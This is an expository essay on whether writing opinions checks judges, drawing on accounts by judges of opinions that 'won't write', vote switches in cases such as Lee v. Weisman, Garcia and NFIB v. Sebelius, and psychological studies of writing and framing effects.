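# Opinion writing as a check on judges, and votes that change when an opinion "won't write"

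## From a first vote to a published opinion

A judicial opinion gives a court's decision in a case and the reasons for it. American courts usually put their opinions in writing, while English judges have long explained their rulings aloud, often without a prepared text. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, attributes the American practice to practical needs, such as those created by the country's great size and a shortage of trained barristers.

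Many American judges think that writing opinions not only informs the public but also disciplines their decisions. They say that a judge who cannot write down acceptable reasons for a result finds that the opinion "won't write" and reconsiders. Sceptics reply that a capable judge can often find respectable legal reasons for either side, so the opinion may only justify a conclusion that the judge reached on other grounds. Their best-known predecessors are the American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s.

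### The steps at the Supreme Court

Who is right depends partly on what happens between the first vote and the final text, and the US Supreme Court is the best place to follow it. Its nine justices choose most of their cases, and four votes are enough to take one. They take about 80 a term out of 5,000 to 7,000 petitions, according to the Court's guide. Each side files a written brief. Then the lawyers argue in open court, usually for half an hour a side. They spend most of that time answering the justices' questions, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*.

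Within days the justices meet in a private conference. No clerk or secretary may enter, and the most junior justice answers the door. The Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority. Accounts differ on when they vote. U.S. Courts describes one round of discussion followed by a second for votes, but Wermiel, in the 2012 column *SCOTUS for law students*, writes that for at least fifty years each justice has given a view and a vote in a single turn. *Behind the Velvet Curtain* (Black and Johnson, 2018), a study of justices' conference notes, also describes a single turn. If the justices do vote this way, the Chief Justice votes before anyone else has spoken.

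A judge's first vote on the outcome, the tentative vote, comes before any opinion exists and can still change. The justices have already tested it somewhat by reading the briefs, hearing the argument and listening to one another. Justice Harry Blackmun, quoted in the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works*, valued the conference as a place where justices could say what they initially believed "only to be proved wrong" by their colleagues. So when judges credit writing with catching a mistake, reading and discussion had already missed it.

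If the Chief Justice voted with the majority, he then chooses who writes the opinion, and he may choose himself. Otherwise the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The author goes over the conference notes with the law clerks, one of whom usually writes the first draft. Wermiel notes that this planning can be delicate after a close vote, since the justices in the majority may agree on who should win but for different reasons. The author then sends the draft to the other eight justices, though sometimes a justice whose vote seems uncertain sees it first.

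The other justices reply in writing. "Please join me" means that a justice signs on. Some ask for changes, from dropping a citation to reworking part of the analysis. Others announce a dissent or wait to see what their colleagues write. The author then revises and circulates new drafts. Justice William Brennan once circulated ten printed drafts before one became the opinion of the Court, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared the work to co-authorship in an interview for the Hoover Institution's *How does the Supreme Court really work* (2025). She said she will reword a passage or drop a side point so that a colleague can join, even when she already has the five votes she needs.

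Dissenters circulate drafts too. Brennan called it a "common experience" that dissents change votes, sometimes enough to make the dissent the majority opinion. U.S. Courts says a dissent becomes the majority opinion only rarely, in close cases. The two remarks are easier to reconcile if dissents fairly often change single votes but seldom change the majority.

A vote switch is a change of side between the tentative vote and the published decision. In an author switch, the judge assigned to write the opinion changes sides. In a joiner switch, a judge changes sides after reading someone else's draft. An author switch is consistent with the claim that a judge may try to write out the reasons for a vote and fail. A joiner switch shows at most that reading a finished argument can change a judge's mind, and a good speech might have done the same.

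Votes and drafts are not final until the Court releases its opinion. When a news organisation published a leaked draft in May 2022, the Supreme Court (2022) said in a press release that the document was authentic but did not represent a decision or any member's final position. The Court announces the decision once all the justices agree that the writing is finished, normally by the end of June.

### Smaller courts, and rulings without reasons

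Most American appeals end before three judges rather than the Supreme Court's nine. The order of events is similar (briefs, sometimes argument, a first vote, an author, a draft), but the author needs only one colleague to make a majority. A trial judge has no colleagues to take a tentative vote with or to comment on a draft, so if an error is caught in the writing before the ruling goes out, the judge has to notice it.

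Trial judges also write much less. They rule on evidence in seconds in the middle of a trial, and no one expects a written explanation. Even after a trial without a jury, the federal rules allow the judge to state the findings aloud in court. Judge Robert Keeton, whom Oldfather quotes, advised writing only when the issue is close and the loser's arguments need an answer. In a few areas the law imposes a reason requirement, a rule or instruction that a decision-maker must state reasons for the decision. Minnesota, for instance, requires written findings from a judge who departs from the state's sentencing guidelines.

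Appeal courts have given themselves similar freedom. Under the Third Circuit rules that Oldfather describes, a panel could affirm in a one-sentence order if the judges were unanimous and thought a written opinion would have no value as precedent or for the institution. The court disposed of roughly 60 percent of its cases by summary order between 1989 and 1996. This is a problem for the view that opinion writing checks judges, because the panel concludes that a case needs no opinion before anyone has tried to write one. The cases that go without the check are therefore the ones in which the judges already feel sure.

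The Supreme Court issues many orders without explaining them. It decides some fifty to eighty argued cases a year and issues thousands of other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026). Most of those orders decline to hear a case, but some settle urgent disputes, at least temporarily, and many of these come without reasons or a record of the votes. In the term that ended in 2025, the justices issued 63 urgent orders and 56 rulings in argued cases, by the count of ProPublica, a news organisation. On September 10, 2026, according to ProPublica's *The New Supreme Court*, they blocked Missouri from using a new congressional map without giving an opinion or the votes. In an earlier dispute over immigration stops in Los Angeles, Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in dissent that it was "anyone's guess" what the majority had thought.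 The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites the passage in arguing that lower courts cannot apply a ruling whose basis they do not know.

Justices sometimes write down their reasons for an order without publishing them, however. A SCOTUSblog writer found in Justice John Paul Stevens's papers that in one emergency case the other justices had replied to his memo over a few days with memos of their own, each giving a vote and some explanation. An outsider comparing reasoned with unreasoned rulings would have misclassified that case as unreasoned.

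### Deciding and justifying

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in 1961 that a judicial opinion should be understood as a justification of the result, not a report of how the judge reached it. In Oldfather's account, Wasserstrom separated the process of discovery, by which a judge arrives at a result, from the process of justification, by which the judge shows that the law supports it. The result might come from anywhere, including a flash of insight while looking at a sunset. An opinion that described the sunset would accurately report how the judge reached the result, but it would not show that the law supports it.

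Martin Golding, another philosopher, compared judging to science. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by the fire and saw the flames move like snakes. Chemists accept or reject the ring on the evidence, however Kekulé came to think of it. Golding thought the same was true of judging. He found it regrettable that a judge might not believe the stated reasons, but held that this had no bearing on whether those reasons were adequate.

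Golding's position is sound, though limited, and it answers a lazy form of scepticism. Suppose a judge decides the outcome on a hunch and only then writes the reasons. Those reasons are post hoc, meaning they had no part in producing the outcome, but they may still be excellent.

The realists worry that the law is often loose enough to supply excellent reasons for both sides. When it is, the adequacy of the stated reasons does not explain why one side won, and the real ground might be a party's race or wealth. Oldfather points out that a lower-court judge who follows the stated law perfectly can still be reversed repeatedly, because the higher court is acting on preferences it has never stated in its opinions.

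Oldfather also objects that Wasserstrom and Golding both treat the decision as a choice of winner, when courts decide more than that. A defendant might win because he was not careless, or because the plaintiff was careless too. The result for the defendant is the same, but the rule for later cases is different. If the rule is part of what the court decides, the judge is still deciding while drafting the reasons, so Oldfather concludes that the decision is incomplete until the justification is complete. He makes an exception for easy cases, where settled law determines the answer and the opinion describes the reasoning fairly accurately.

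Deciding a case and justifying the decision are different activities, but they can overlap. Judges could therefore be right that writing an opinion can change their vote, though the overlap doesn't prove it.

### What drafting can do to a first vote

Drafting an opinion can leave every vote unchanged. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 case that ended the constitutional right to abortion, looks like an example. The five justices who reportedly made up the majority at conference also signed the published opinion, as MS NOW's *Ask Jordan* recounts. But the example is imperfect because a draft leaked, and the *New York Times* later reported that the leak had helped to lock in the result while two justices were looking for a middle position.

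Drafting can also change the legal reason for a decision without changing the outcome, as when a judge sets out to write that the defendant was not careless and ends up writing that the plaintiff was. This kind of change is the hardest to trace afterwards, because the justices' docket sheets record little besides votes to affirm or reverse. Black and Johnson give the example of *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which Justice Stephen Breyer voted with the majority although he thought the dispute did not belong in court. On a docket sheet, they suggest, his vote would look like any other vote to affirm.

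A justice's vote can also change during drafting. In 2012 the Court upheld President Obama's health care law, with Chief Justice John Roberts joining the liberal justices. Days later the reporter Jan Crawford, citing two sources, wrote that Roberts had sided at conference with the conservatives, who were ready to strike down the requirement to buy insurance, and had switched afterwards, changing the outcome. Drafting the opinion may not have caused the switch. In the weeks after a conference, justices also talk to colleagues, read their memos and know what the newspapers are saying, any of which could change a vote.

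### The question to test

The useful question is therefore whether some outcomes would have been different had no reasons been written. If so, having to write reasons constrained the judges. This question is narrower than whether opinions are honest or well argued. A fair-minded judge who writes a superb opinion is not constrained if the result was never in doubt, whereas a prejudiced judge may be constrained into giving up a favoured result because the reasons look indefensible on paper. Constraint can also make a decision worse, since a judge might abandon the right answer because it is hard to put into words.

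Published opinions cannot show how often the need to write an opinion changes a judge's vote, however many one reads, because they include only the opinions that judges managed to write. Suppose one judge starts out for the plaintiff, gets stuck while drafting the opinion, and writes for the defendant instead. Another judge favours the defendant from the start. Their published opinions could be identical, and the only evidence that writing changed the first judge's vote would be the discarded draft.

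Expert readers do try to infer from published opinions what happened before them. In June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 against a Rastafarian prisoner who had sued after prison guards cut off his dreadlocks. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, guessed in *Did Justice Jackson Lose The Majority In Landor To Justice Gorsuch?* (2026) that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson had first had the majority and lost it. The evidence was circumstantial. Her dissent ran to 33 pages, against 18 for Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, and contained the kind of historical research expected in a majority opinion. The decision also came late, and she had no majority opinion from that month's arguments. The guess is reasonable, but long dissents and slow cases have other explanations, and even a correct guess would show only that someone's vote had changed.

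Private papers are better evidence. A justice's conference notes and drafts can show who voted which way before the writing began, and Black and Johnson describe the papers of retired justices as the only systematic source on what happens in conference. But the justices own these papers and decide who can see them and when. Thurgood Marshall's became public when he died, while David Souter gave his to a historical society on condition that they stay closed for fifty years after his death, according to *For Supreme Court justices, secrecy is part of the job*, an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Even complete papers would show only how a judge voted before and after the writing, not how the same judge would have ended up voting with nothing to write. To study that, researchers have to ask judges what they think happened, or set up an experiment in which some people must write reasons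 and others need not.

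## What judges report when an opinion "won't write"

For more than eighty years, judges have written about opinions that "won't write," but they do not always mean the same thing by the phrase. One judge finds that the precedents support the opposite result, another that an argument convincing at conference has a gap, and another that the evidence lacks a fact the ruling needs. A judge could catch some of these errors by reading more carefully, without writing an opinion.

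### Where the draft breaks down

The oldest and best-known statement about evidence comes from Judge Jerome Frank of the federal appeals court in New York. In 1942 he wrote the opinion in *United States v. Forness*, a dispute over a few dollars of unpaid rent on land belonging to the Seneca Nation. Federal judges must state their findings of fact after a trial without a jury, and Frank thought this requirement mattered more for making trial judges careful than for helping the appeals courts. Often, he wrote, a strong impression of the facts "gives way when it comes to expressing that impression on paper." For instance, a judge might leave the courtroom sure that a driver saw the oncoming truck, then discover while drafting that no witness said so.

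This is a surprising view for Frank, a leading legal realist whose book *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) mocked the idea that judges simply reason from rules to results. He evidently still thought that writing down the facts did judges some good.

Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court, worried more about later cases, because an appeal court's solution becomes a precedent. Traynor (1957), in *Some Open Questions on the Work of State Appellate Courts*, called writing "thinking at its hardest" and reported that a judge's tentative views often "will not jell" when written down. A result may look fair between the two parties, but to justify it the judge has to state a rule that he or she might hate to apply in later cases.

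Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge from Louisiana, did much to popularize the phrase. In a review of *The Ways of a Judge*, a book by fellow appeals judge Frank Coffin, Rubin (1981) wrote that most judges had been through something Coffin described. They read the briefs, study the record, decide to affirm or reverse, and start on the opinion. Then they find that they cannot reach the result they want "in acceptable professional form." Other lawyers set that standard, so a judge who applied it might still believe the first result was right but give it up because no respectable argument supported it.

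Richard Posner, who sat on the federal appeals court in Chicago, attributed the difficulty to flawed reasoning. In a 1995 article that Oldfather quotes, he said that an argument that seemed sound in the head may look "half-baked" once written down, because the writer starts reading it as a stranger would. In *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013), Posner also called writing "a process of discovery rather than just of rendition," because the search for words produces new ideas. If so, a judge could change sides after finding a better argument for the other party while writing, even if the original draft was defensible.

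Thomas Baker, a law professor, explained in 1993 that "It won't write that way" means a tentative vote did not survive reading the record, researching the law and drafting the opinion, only the last of which is writing. Posner likewise describes a law clerk who finds, while drafting, a problem that neither clerk nor judge had noticed before the argument. In busy courts, drafting may be the first time anyone in the judge's office goes through the whole record with the result in mind. An opinion may sometimes "not write" because nobody had read the case properly, and a judge who had to prepare a careful talk about it might have caught the same mistake.

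Patricia Wald joined the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 1979 and was its chief judge from 1986 to 1991. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995), she wrote that the "true test" of an agreed result comes when the author reasons it out on paper, because the author then feels responsible for the logic and for the opinion's effect on the rest of the law. She said it was "not so unusual" to alter or even switch the intended rationale or result midway because "it just won't write." Her wording covers both new legal reasons for the same outcome and vote switches, but she did not say which happened more often.

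Wald was talking only about published opinions, which judges may labour over for weeks or months, a condition that people who repeat the phrase tend to drop. Most cases get a short unpublished ruling, and she thought that writing one in a few hours to explain a settled result invited "no backward looks or self-doubt." In the year to September 1994 the federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones. When Wald joined her own court, it almost never disposed of a criminal appeal without an opinion. By 1995 it decided 72 percent of them that way.

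Judges choose which cases get a longer, published opinion, and their choices vary widely. Wald compared two respected colleagues who sat on the same number of cases. One wrote 23 published opinions for the court and 31 unpublished ones, while the other wrote 34 published and 3 unpublished. A committee of lawyers once applied the court's own criteria and questioned 40 percent of its decisions not to publish. Wald still thought that most of the unpublished results were probably right. But if her account is right, the check she describes operated in only about a quarter of federal appeals, and judges could avoid it in many of the cases where they might have needed it. She had seen colleagues agree on a result and leave it unpublished to avoid arguing in public about which law controlled.

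State courts also seem unconvinced that judges need to write in order to decide. In *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts* (2025), Milner counts nine states, out of the 42 with an intermediate appeal court, that let that court decide appeals with no writing at all. Milner rejects the usual defence, that judges can decide well from the parties' arguments and the trial court's ruling. That defence is hard to reconcile with what Traynor, Rubin and Wald report, but courts with judges like them rely on it every week.

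### Kennedy and the graduation prayer

None of the judges names a case in these passages. They could hardly do so without revealing private deliberations, but it means nobody can check what they say. Information about particular cases has to come from the files of judges who have died or retired. The most useful are Justice Harry Blackmun's, which the Library of Congress opened in 2004, five years after his death. The reporter Linda Greenhouse drew on them for *Becoming Justice Blackmun* (2005).

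*Lee v. Weisman* concerned a prayer at a public middle school graduation in Providence, Rhode Island. The principal had invited a rabbi to give it, and a pupil's father sued. The lower courts ruled for the family. At the Supreme Court's conference in November 1991, the justices voted 5–4 to reverse and allow the prayer, with Justice Anthony Kennedy in the majority. Chief Justice William Rehnquist assigned him to write the opinion.

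Kennedy drafted the opinion to reverse. At the end of March 1992, nearly five months after the vote, he wrote to Blackmun that "my draft looked quite wrong" and that he had rewritten it in favour of the objecting student. Blackmun, who now had the right to assign the opinion, left it with Kennedy. In June the Court ruled 5–4 against the school. Kennedy's opinion held that school officials had directed a religious exercise and that a teenager could not realistically skip her graduation or ignore the pressure to stand in respectful silence.

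Kennedy's switch fits the judges' claim better than any other recorded case. He was writing the opinion when he changed his vote, the change reversed the outcome, and he gave his reason in writing while the case was still pending. The switch also closely fits Rubin's description, because Kennedy voted, tried to justify the vote, disliked what he saw and changed it.

Kennedy did not tell Blackmun what looked wrong, and the published opinion gives only a hint. In an earlier case, *County of Allegheny v. ACLU* (1989), he had argued that government support for religion goes too far when it coerces people. A draft allowing the prayer would probably have had to explain why a fourteen-year-old at her own graduation was not coerced, and that explanation might have been hard to write convincingly. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that standing quietly while others pray coerces nobody, and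 he ridiculed Kennedy's reasoning as amateur psychology.

The other explanation is that Kennedy was reconsidering his positions that spring anyway. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the abortion case of the same term, he also left the side he had taken at conference, even though Rehnquist, not he, was writing the majority opinion. Kennedy settled on his new position in talks with two colleagues. Whatever changed his mind in *Casey* may also have changed it in *Lee*, and "my draft looked quite wrong" is a dignified thing to tell a colleague whatever the real reason. Still, the note deserves more weight than that guess, because Kennedy had no obvious need to mention his draft and could have written simply that he had reconsidered.

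### Blackmun and the transit workers

Blackmun had done something similar eight years earlier. In 1976 he had cast the fifth vote in *National League of Cities v. Usery*, which held that Congress could not impose federal wage rules on the states in areas of "traditional governmental functions," and had written a short separate opinion admitting some unease. The question in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* was whether a city's bus system was such a function. If it was, its workers had no right to overtime pay under federal law.

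The justices first heard the case in March 1984 and voted 5–4 for the transit authority, with Blackmun again in the majority. Chief Justice Warren Burger assigned him the opinion. In June Blackmun told his colleagues that he now sided with the workers, and he circulated a draft opinion in their favor. With the term nearly over, the Court ordered a second argument and asked the lawyers to address whether it should reconsider the 1976 ruling. In February 1985 the Court overruled that decision, 5–4, in an opinion by Blackmun.

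Unlike Kennedy, Blackmun publicly explained his difficulty. He noted that lower courts applying the 1976 test had treated running a city airport and licensing drivers as traditional functions, but not running a telephone system or regulating traffic on public roads. The Court, he wrote, found it "difficult, if not impossible, to identify an organizing principle" that would separate the two groups. An opinion for the transit authority had to explain why a bus system belonged in the first group, and he could not find a principle that put it there. This is almost exactly Traynor's complaint, because Blackmun could have announced a result for San Antonio but could not state a rule that would decide the next city's case.

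Even here it isn't clear whose writing changed the vote. One of Blackmun's clerks, who was helping him prepare the opinion, had come to think that no principled line existed and pressed him to reverse. To the extent that the clerk found the opinion unworkable and Blackmun read about it, the episode resembles a joiner switch, although formally it is an author switch. The need to produce an opinion may still have mattered, since otherwise the clerk would have had no reason to look for the line. Blackmun also had earlier doubts. He had voted for federal power in two related cases in 1982 and 1983, so switching in 1984 may not have required a large change in his views.

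His difficulty did not trouble the dissenters much either. Rehnquist, who had written the 1976 opinion, declined to "spell out further the fine points" of the principle and said he was confident that it would one day command a majority again. Fried, in *Scholars and Judges* (2000), quotes the passage to illustrate how a dissent can threaten to become law. The passage also illustrates that the author of a majority opinion has to supply a workable rule, while a dissenter can leave it for another day. A judge might therefore find that an opinion won't write for the Court but can easily be written as a dissent.

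### Roberts and the health care law

No private papers are available for *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the 2012 health care case, and the evidence comes from reporters' anonymous sources. In Jan Crawford's account, Chief Justice John Roberts sided with the four other conservatives at the end of March, assigned himself the opinion, and began drafting it to strike down the requirement to buy insurance. By sometime in May, his allies thought he was wavering. They lobbied him unsuccessfully for weeks, Justice Kennedy hardest of all.

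In the decision released on June 28, Roberts kept half of his first position. He agreed with the conservatives that Congress could not use its power to regulate commerce to order people to buy insurance, but he and the four liberals upheld the requirement as a tax on people who go without it. It is plausible that an opinion striking down the law "wouldn't write." Its author would have had to reject every power that might support the law, and the government had offered the tax power as a fallback. Precedent also required the justices to adopt any reasonable reading of a statute that would save it. Roberts may have written the commerce section easily and got stuck on the tax section.

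Nobody with knowledge of the case has said that this is what happened. Crawford reported that at least one conservative justice asked Roberts to explain himself and was not satisfied with the answer. She noted that he follows press coverage, which was then full of warnings about the Court's reputation. Joan Biskupic's 2019 biography, *The Chief*, describes something closer to a negotiation, in which Roberts looked for a middle way with Kennedy, failed to find one, and turned to Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan. Both joined him in a 7–2 vote to limit another part of the law, the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

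Reporters also disagree about what Roberts wrote. Paul Campos, a law professor, reported in *Salon* days after the ruling that most of the conservatives' joint dissent had begun in Roberts's own office as the majority opinion. Crawford's sources denied it. If Campos was right, *NFIB* is close to a counterexample, because the opinion striking down the law had already been largely written, and four justices thought it good enough to publish. But even on Crawford's version, four justices worked through the tax argument, rejected it and signed the dissent. This shows that the opinion could be written, and that at most Roberts was unwilling to write it.

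A June 2025 report about Justice Amy Coney Barrett raises the same difficulty in a smaller case. Jodi Kantor of the *New York Times* wrote, citing people who knew of the process, that Roberts had assigned Barrett one of her first majority opinions, in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), a dispute over whether a pipeline company could take land owned by New Jersey. According to Kantor, Barrett was to rule for the company but changed her mind. The company won anyway, 5–4, with Barrett dissenting. If she found that an opinion for the company would not write, Roberts was still able to write one within a few months.

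These cases and Scalia's dissent in *Lee* suggest that "it won't write" usually means a particular judge, given his or her past votes and standards of proof, can't produce an opinion that he or she is willing to sign. The law seldom makes an opinion impossible for every judge. This is a weaker constraint than the phrase implies, though in a 5–4 case one judge's scruples are enough to change the result.

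### Opinions that wrote without trouble

A judge sometimes writes an opinion for the court while disagreeing with part of it. In 2020 Judge Edith Jones, of the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote for the court in *Stratta v. Roe*. Landowners had accused a local agency of taking their groundwater, and the court revived most of their suit. But it upheld the dismissal of a free speech claim by a landowner who sat on the agency's board and had not been allowed to raise his complaints at a public meeting. Jones "respectfully" dissented from part of her own opinion. She thought state law let the landowner ask about a new subject to get it onto the agenda of a later meeting.

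Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, guessed that something had changed between the first draft and publication. Her two colleagues may instead have outvoted her on that one point from the start, and she may have written it up as the job required. In either case, she gave acceptable reasons for a conclusion she thought was wrong, and writing them did not change her mind.

Jones was unusual mainly in saying so. Wald reports that when several rationales would support a result, the author uses the one that can hold a majority, whether or not the author prefers it. Fried, who sat on the highest court of Massachusetts before returning to teaching, describes a draft as an institutional product from the first page, because the author is trying to keep enough colleagues' votes. He adds that his chief justice once asked him to "lower the level of performance" in a draft that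 nobody disagreed with. Having to win colleagues' agreement also disciplines an author, but it tests whether two or three other people will sign. Judges who say that writing tests their own convictions are describing a different test, and Jones's opinion shows that an opinion can pass one without passing the other.

Other opinions were published with mistakes that drafting might have been expected to catch. Judge Andrew Hurwitz's *When Judges Err* (2014) collects several. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Supreme Court barred the death penalty for the rape of a child, partly because Congress had not included that crime when it expanded the list of federal capital crimes. But Congress had added it to military law two years earlier. The lawyers on both sides missed this, as did the many outside groups that filed briefs, Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, and the justices who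 read it. Drafting can show an author that a step in the argument is weak, but it doesn't reveal a statute nobody has mentioned. When the government pointed out the omission, the Court amended a footnote and explained why the military law made no difference.

Hurwitz describes a more awkward case from Arizona, *Rhue v. Dawson* (1992). An appeal court said that the trial judge should not have let the jury hear about the defendant's alleged alcoholism, but that the error did not count because the defence had failed to object. The defence pointed out that it had objected. The same judges then issued an amended opinion holding that the evidence had been admissible after all, and the result stayed as it was. Hurwitz represented the losing side and tells readers to discount his view accordingly, but the content of the two opinions does not depend on his view.

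A judge can also catch an error after an opinion is published. In 2019 Judge Don Willett, a colleague of Jones, withdrew his support from a ruling he had joined, which let an injured police officer sue an organiser of a protest. *A Conservative Judge Changes His Mind*, a commentary in The Appeal, quotes him as having had "a judicial change of heart." Willett now doubted that Louisiana law allowed such a suit, and he thought the panel had also mishandled the free speech question. The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside because the appeals court should first have asked Louisiana's own courts about the state law. Willett put his new view in writing, and perhaps writing helped him reach it, but drafting and circulating the first opinion had not led the panel to catch the problems he later saw.

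### Judges as witnesses

These failures affect how far to trust the general statements, because a judge is badly placed to notice them. Judges remember a draft that collapses after three weeks, but a weak opinion that comes out smoothly on the first try feels to its author like a strong one. Rubin was probably right that most judges had known an opinion not to write, but neither he nor anyone else could say from experience how many bad votes had written perfectly well.

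Judges also have an interest in the claim that writing restrains them. American federal judges are unelected and hard to remove, and Wald says they write opinions partly to strengthen an "arguably shaky authority." Their power looks much less arbitrary if having to give reasons restrains them. Most of the best-known statements of the claim come from people who were arguing for more or better judicial writing at the time. Frank wanted trial judges to take their findings seriously, Wald was protesting against unpublished rulings, and Posner wanted judges to stop delegating their opinions to clerks. These motives don't make them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

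Posner, one of the claim's main supporters, also gives the strongest reason for caution. He says that judges tend not to be candid about how they decide, and that those who sincerely believe only the law influences their votes are fooling themselves. He also says that in difficult appeals a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side, and that judges often treat the opinion as a brief for a vote already cast. These views are hard to reconcile with the claim that writing regularly overturns votes in hard cases, because if a judge can write either opinion, neither should fail.

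The two beliefs are compatible if writing an opinion mostly checks judges in cases that looked easier than they were, where a judge thinks at conference that the precedents support one side and finds while drafting that they don't. In a case that was open all along, the judge will find adequate reasons for whichever side won the vote. Writing would then be a decent safeguard against carelessness but a poor one against prejudice, because a judge's sympathies can influence the vote most in open cases.

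Statements that cut against the speaker's interest deserve more credit. Wald says that in virtually all cases a judge "picks her rhetoric to foreshadow the result." This undermines the flattering picture of opinion writing as a check on judges, and she had no reason to invent it. Posner similarly says that once judges have announced even a tentative vote, embarrassment may keep them from changing it in response to their colleagues' arguments. If that holds for drafting too, some judges will notice that an opinion is going badly and press on. The recorded switches would then come from judges who found the problem serious enough, or the embarrassment small enough, to admit it.

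Judges seldom admit mistakes in public. Hurwitz found many who explained how their view of the law had evolved, but very few who said they had simply got something wrong. He reports that over five years his court amended 593 published opinions and 107 unpublished ones, mostly without explaining the change. Many of the changes were trivial, but the lack of explanation makes it hard to learn from the others.

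This is why a two-line note can be better evidence than a chapter of reminiscence. Kennedy wrote to Blackmun about a particular draft while the case was pending, and Blackmun knew how he had first voted and would soon see the new version. Kennedy had little time to improve the story and some risk of being contradicted if he did. Judges looking back on a career are summarising hundreds of cases, and a familiar professional saying can shape what they remember. The note still has limits, because Kennedy wrote it after he had changed sides and to someone who would welcome the news. The draft in which he tried and failed to defend the school would be better evidence, but what is publicly known of it is his own verdict.

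## How writing out reasons can change a decision

Kennedy did not tell Blackmun how drafting had shown him something that the briefs, the argument and the conference had not. Legal scholars and psychologists have suggested several explanations. One requires only a text that the judge can reread, while others require the judge to compose it, to state a rule for other cases, or to expect hostile readers. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them.

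Suppose a state statute gives a tenant ten days after receiving an eviction notice to file an answer, and a tenant who misses the deadline can no longer contest the eviction. A notice reaches a man's apartment on March 1, while he is in the hospital overnight. He finds it when he comes home on March 2, counts ten days from then, and files on March 12, one day late. The trial judge rules for the landlord, and the tenant appeals. One of the three appeal judges thinks it absurd that a man should lose his home over one day and a hospital stay. She votes to excuse the delay, a colleague agrees, and she is assigned to write the opinion.

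### An argument that stays put

She had explained her vote at conference in a few sentences. The man was ill, he was only a day late, the landlord lost nothing by the delay, and in any case the landlord's agent had told him on the phone that March 12 would be fine. Nobody challenged these reasons, perhaps because anyone who doubted one was already listening to the next.

Oldfather describes the advantage of text in much this way. Speech vanishes once spoken, so a listener has to spend effort remembering it, but a reader can go back over a written argument and spend that effort judging whether it works. Some scholars he cites doubt that people could have made wide use of syllogisms without writing. A syllogism derives a conclusion from a general statement and a particular one, as legal arguments often do. For instance, a late answer counts if the landlord agrees to accept it, this landlord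 agreed, and so the answer counts.

When the judge writes out that argument, she has to cite a page of the trial record to show that the landlord agreed. She searches the transcript for the phone call and doesn't find it. The tenant's lawyer mentioned it while arguing the appeal, but no witness had testified to it, and an appeal court cannot take a fact on a lawyer's word. So she has to drop that ground. When she made the argument aloud, she never had to separate the call from the illness and the single day, and the points sounded stronger together than any of them was alone.

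She did not need to write anything to discover this gap. Oldfather notes that a transcript of speech is also a text, so a judge who read a transcript of her own remarks at conference, or a draft by someone else, might have noticed it too.

### Working out what the argument is

Her next idea is that the answer was on time. The man had ten days from receipt, and he didn't receive the notice until he came home. She could say this to a colleague without hesitation. But a stranger reading the opinion will need to know what "receipt" means, so she starts writing a definition and finds that the legislature already has one. She had been using the word in its everyday sense for weeks, but under the statute a tenant receives a notice when it reaches his home, whether or not he is there.

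This discovery fits an account of writing that the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia gave in 1987, which Oldfather applies to judges. The account describes two ways of writing. In "knowledge telling", writers retrieve what they already know, check roughly that it fits the topic, and turn it into sentences, much as they would in conversation. Young and unpractised writers mostly work this way, and they do little reorganising or editing. In "knowledge transforming", writers work on both what they believe about the subject and how to put it to a reader, and problems with one keep raising problems with the other. In Bereiter and Scardamalia's example, a writer sees that many readers won't know a key term, looks for a definition, realises that he has no clear idea of the term himself, and rethinks his point. The judge went through the same steps, except that she started with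 a clear but mistaken idea of "receipt".

Most writers fall somewhere between the two, and a good deal of judicial writing is probably close to knowledge telling. Oldfather gives the example of a defendant whose only complaint on appeal is that the jury should not have believed a witness. The judge knows before she starts that the law leaves that question to juries, so writing the opinion changes nothing. The quick unpublished rulings that Wald thought invited no self-doubt are likely to be similar. Oldfather also quotes another psychologist, Ronald Kellogg, who compared writing anything longer or less routine to "digging ditches". People avoid such work when they can, and a judge who has written fifty eviction opinions can probably write the next one largely from memory.

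Sieck and Yates tested in 1997 whether writing changes what people choose. They studied framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In the standard example, a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between two programmes to fight it. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group reads that under the first programme 400 people will die, while under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Both versions describe the same outcomes, but most people choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

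Sieck and Yates ran three experiments in which some people wrote out their thinking about such a problem. Oldfather reports that in all three, the people who wrote were less influenced by the frame. The researchers suggested that writing makes people work actively with the information, which reveals features that the frame had hidden. According to Global Cognition, a website on thinking skills, the people who wrote were also more confident that they had chosen well. Their confidence might be justified, or they may partly have talked themselves into their choices.

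Briefly explaining a choice does not seem to be enough to reduce framing effects. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 365 Princeton students up to seven framing problems and asked some of them to state briefly their reason for each choice. Every problem produced a substantial framing effect, and having to give a reason did not reduce these effects. On the disease problem, 28 percent chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 68 percent when it was about deaths. On a choice between cancer treatments, 27 percent preferred radiation when they read survival rates and 51 percent when they read the matching death rates. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that Sieck and Yates had found their reduction on the disease problem only after making participants spend 50 minutes on it before choosing.

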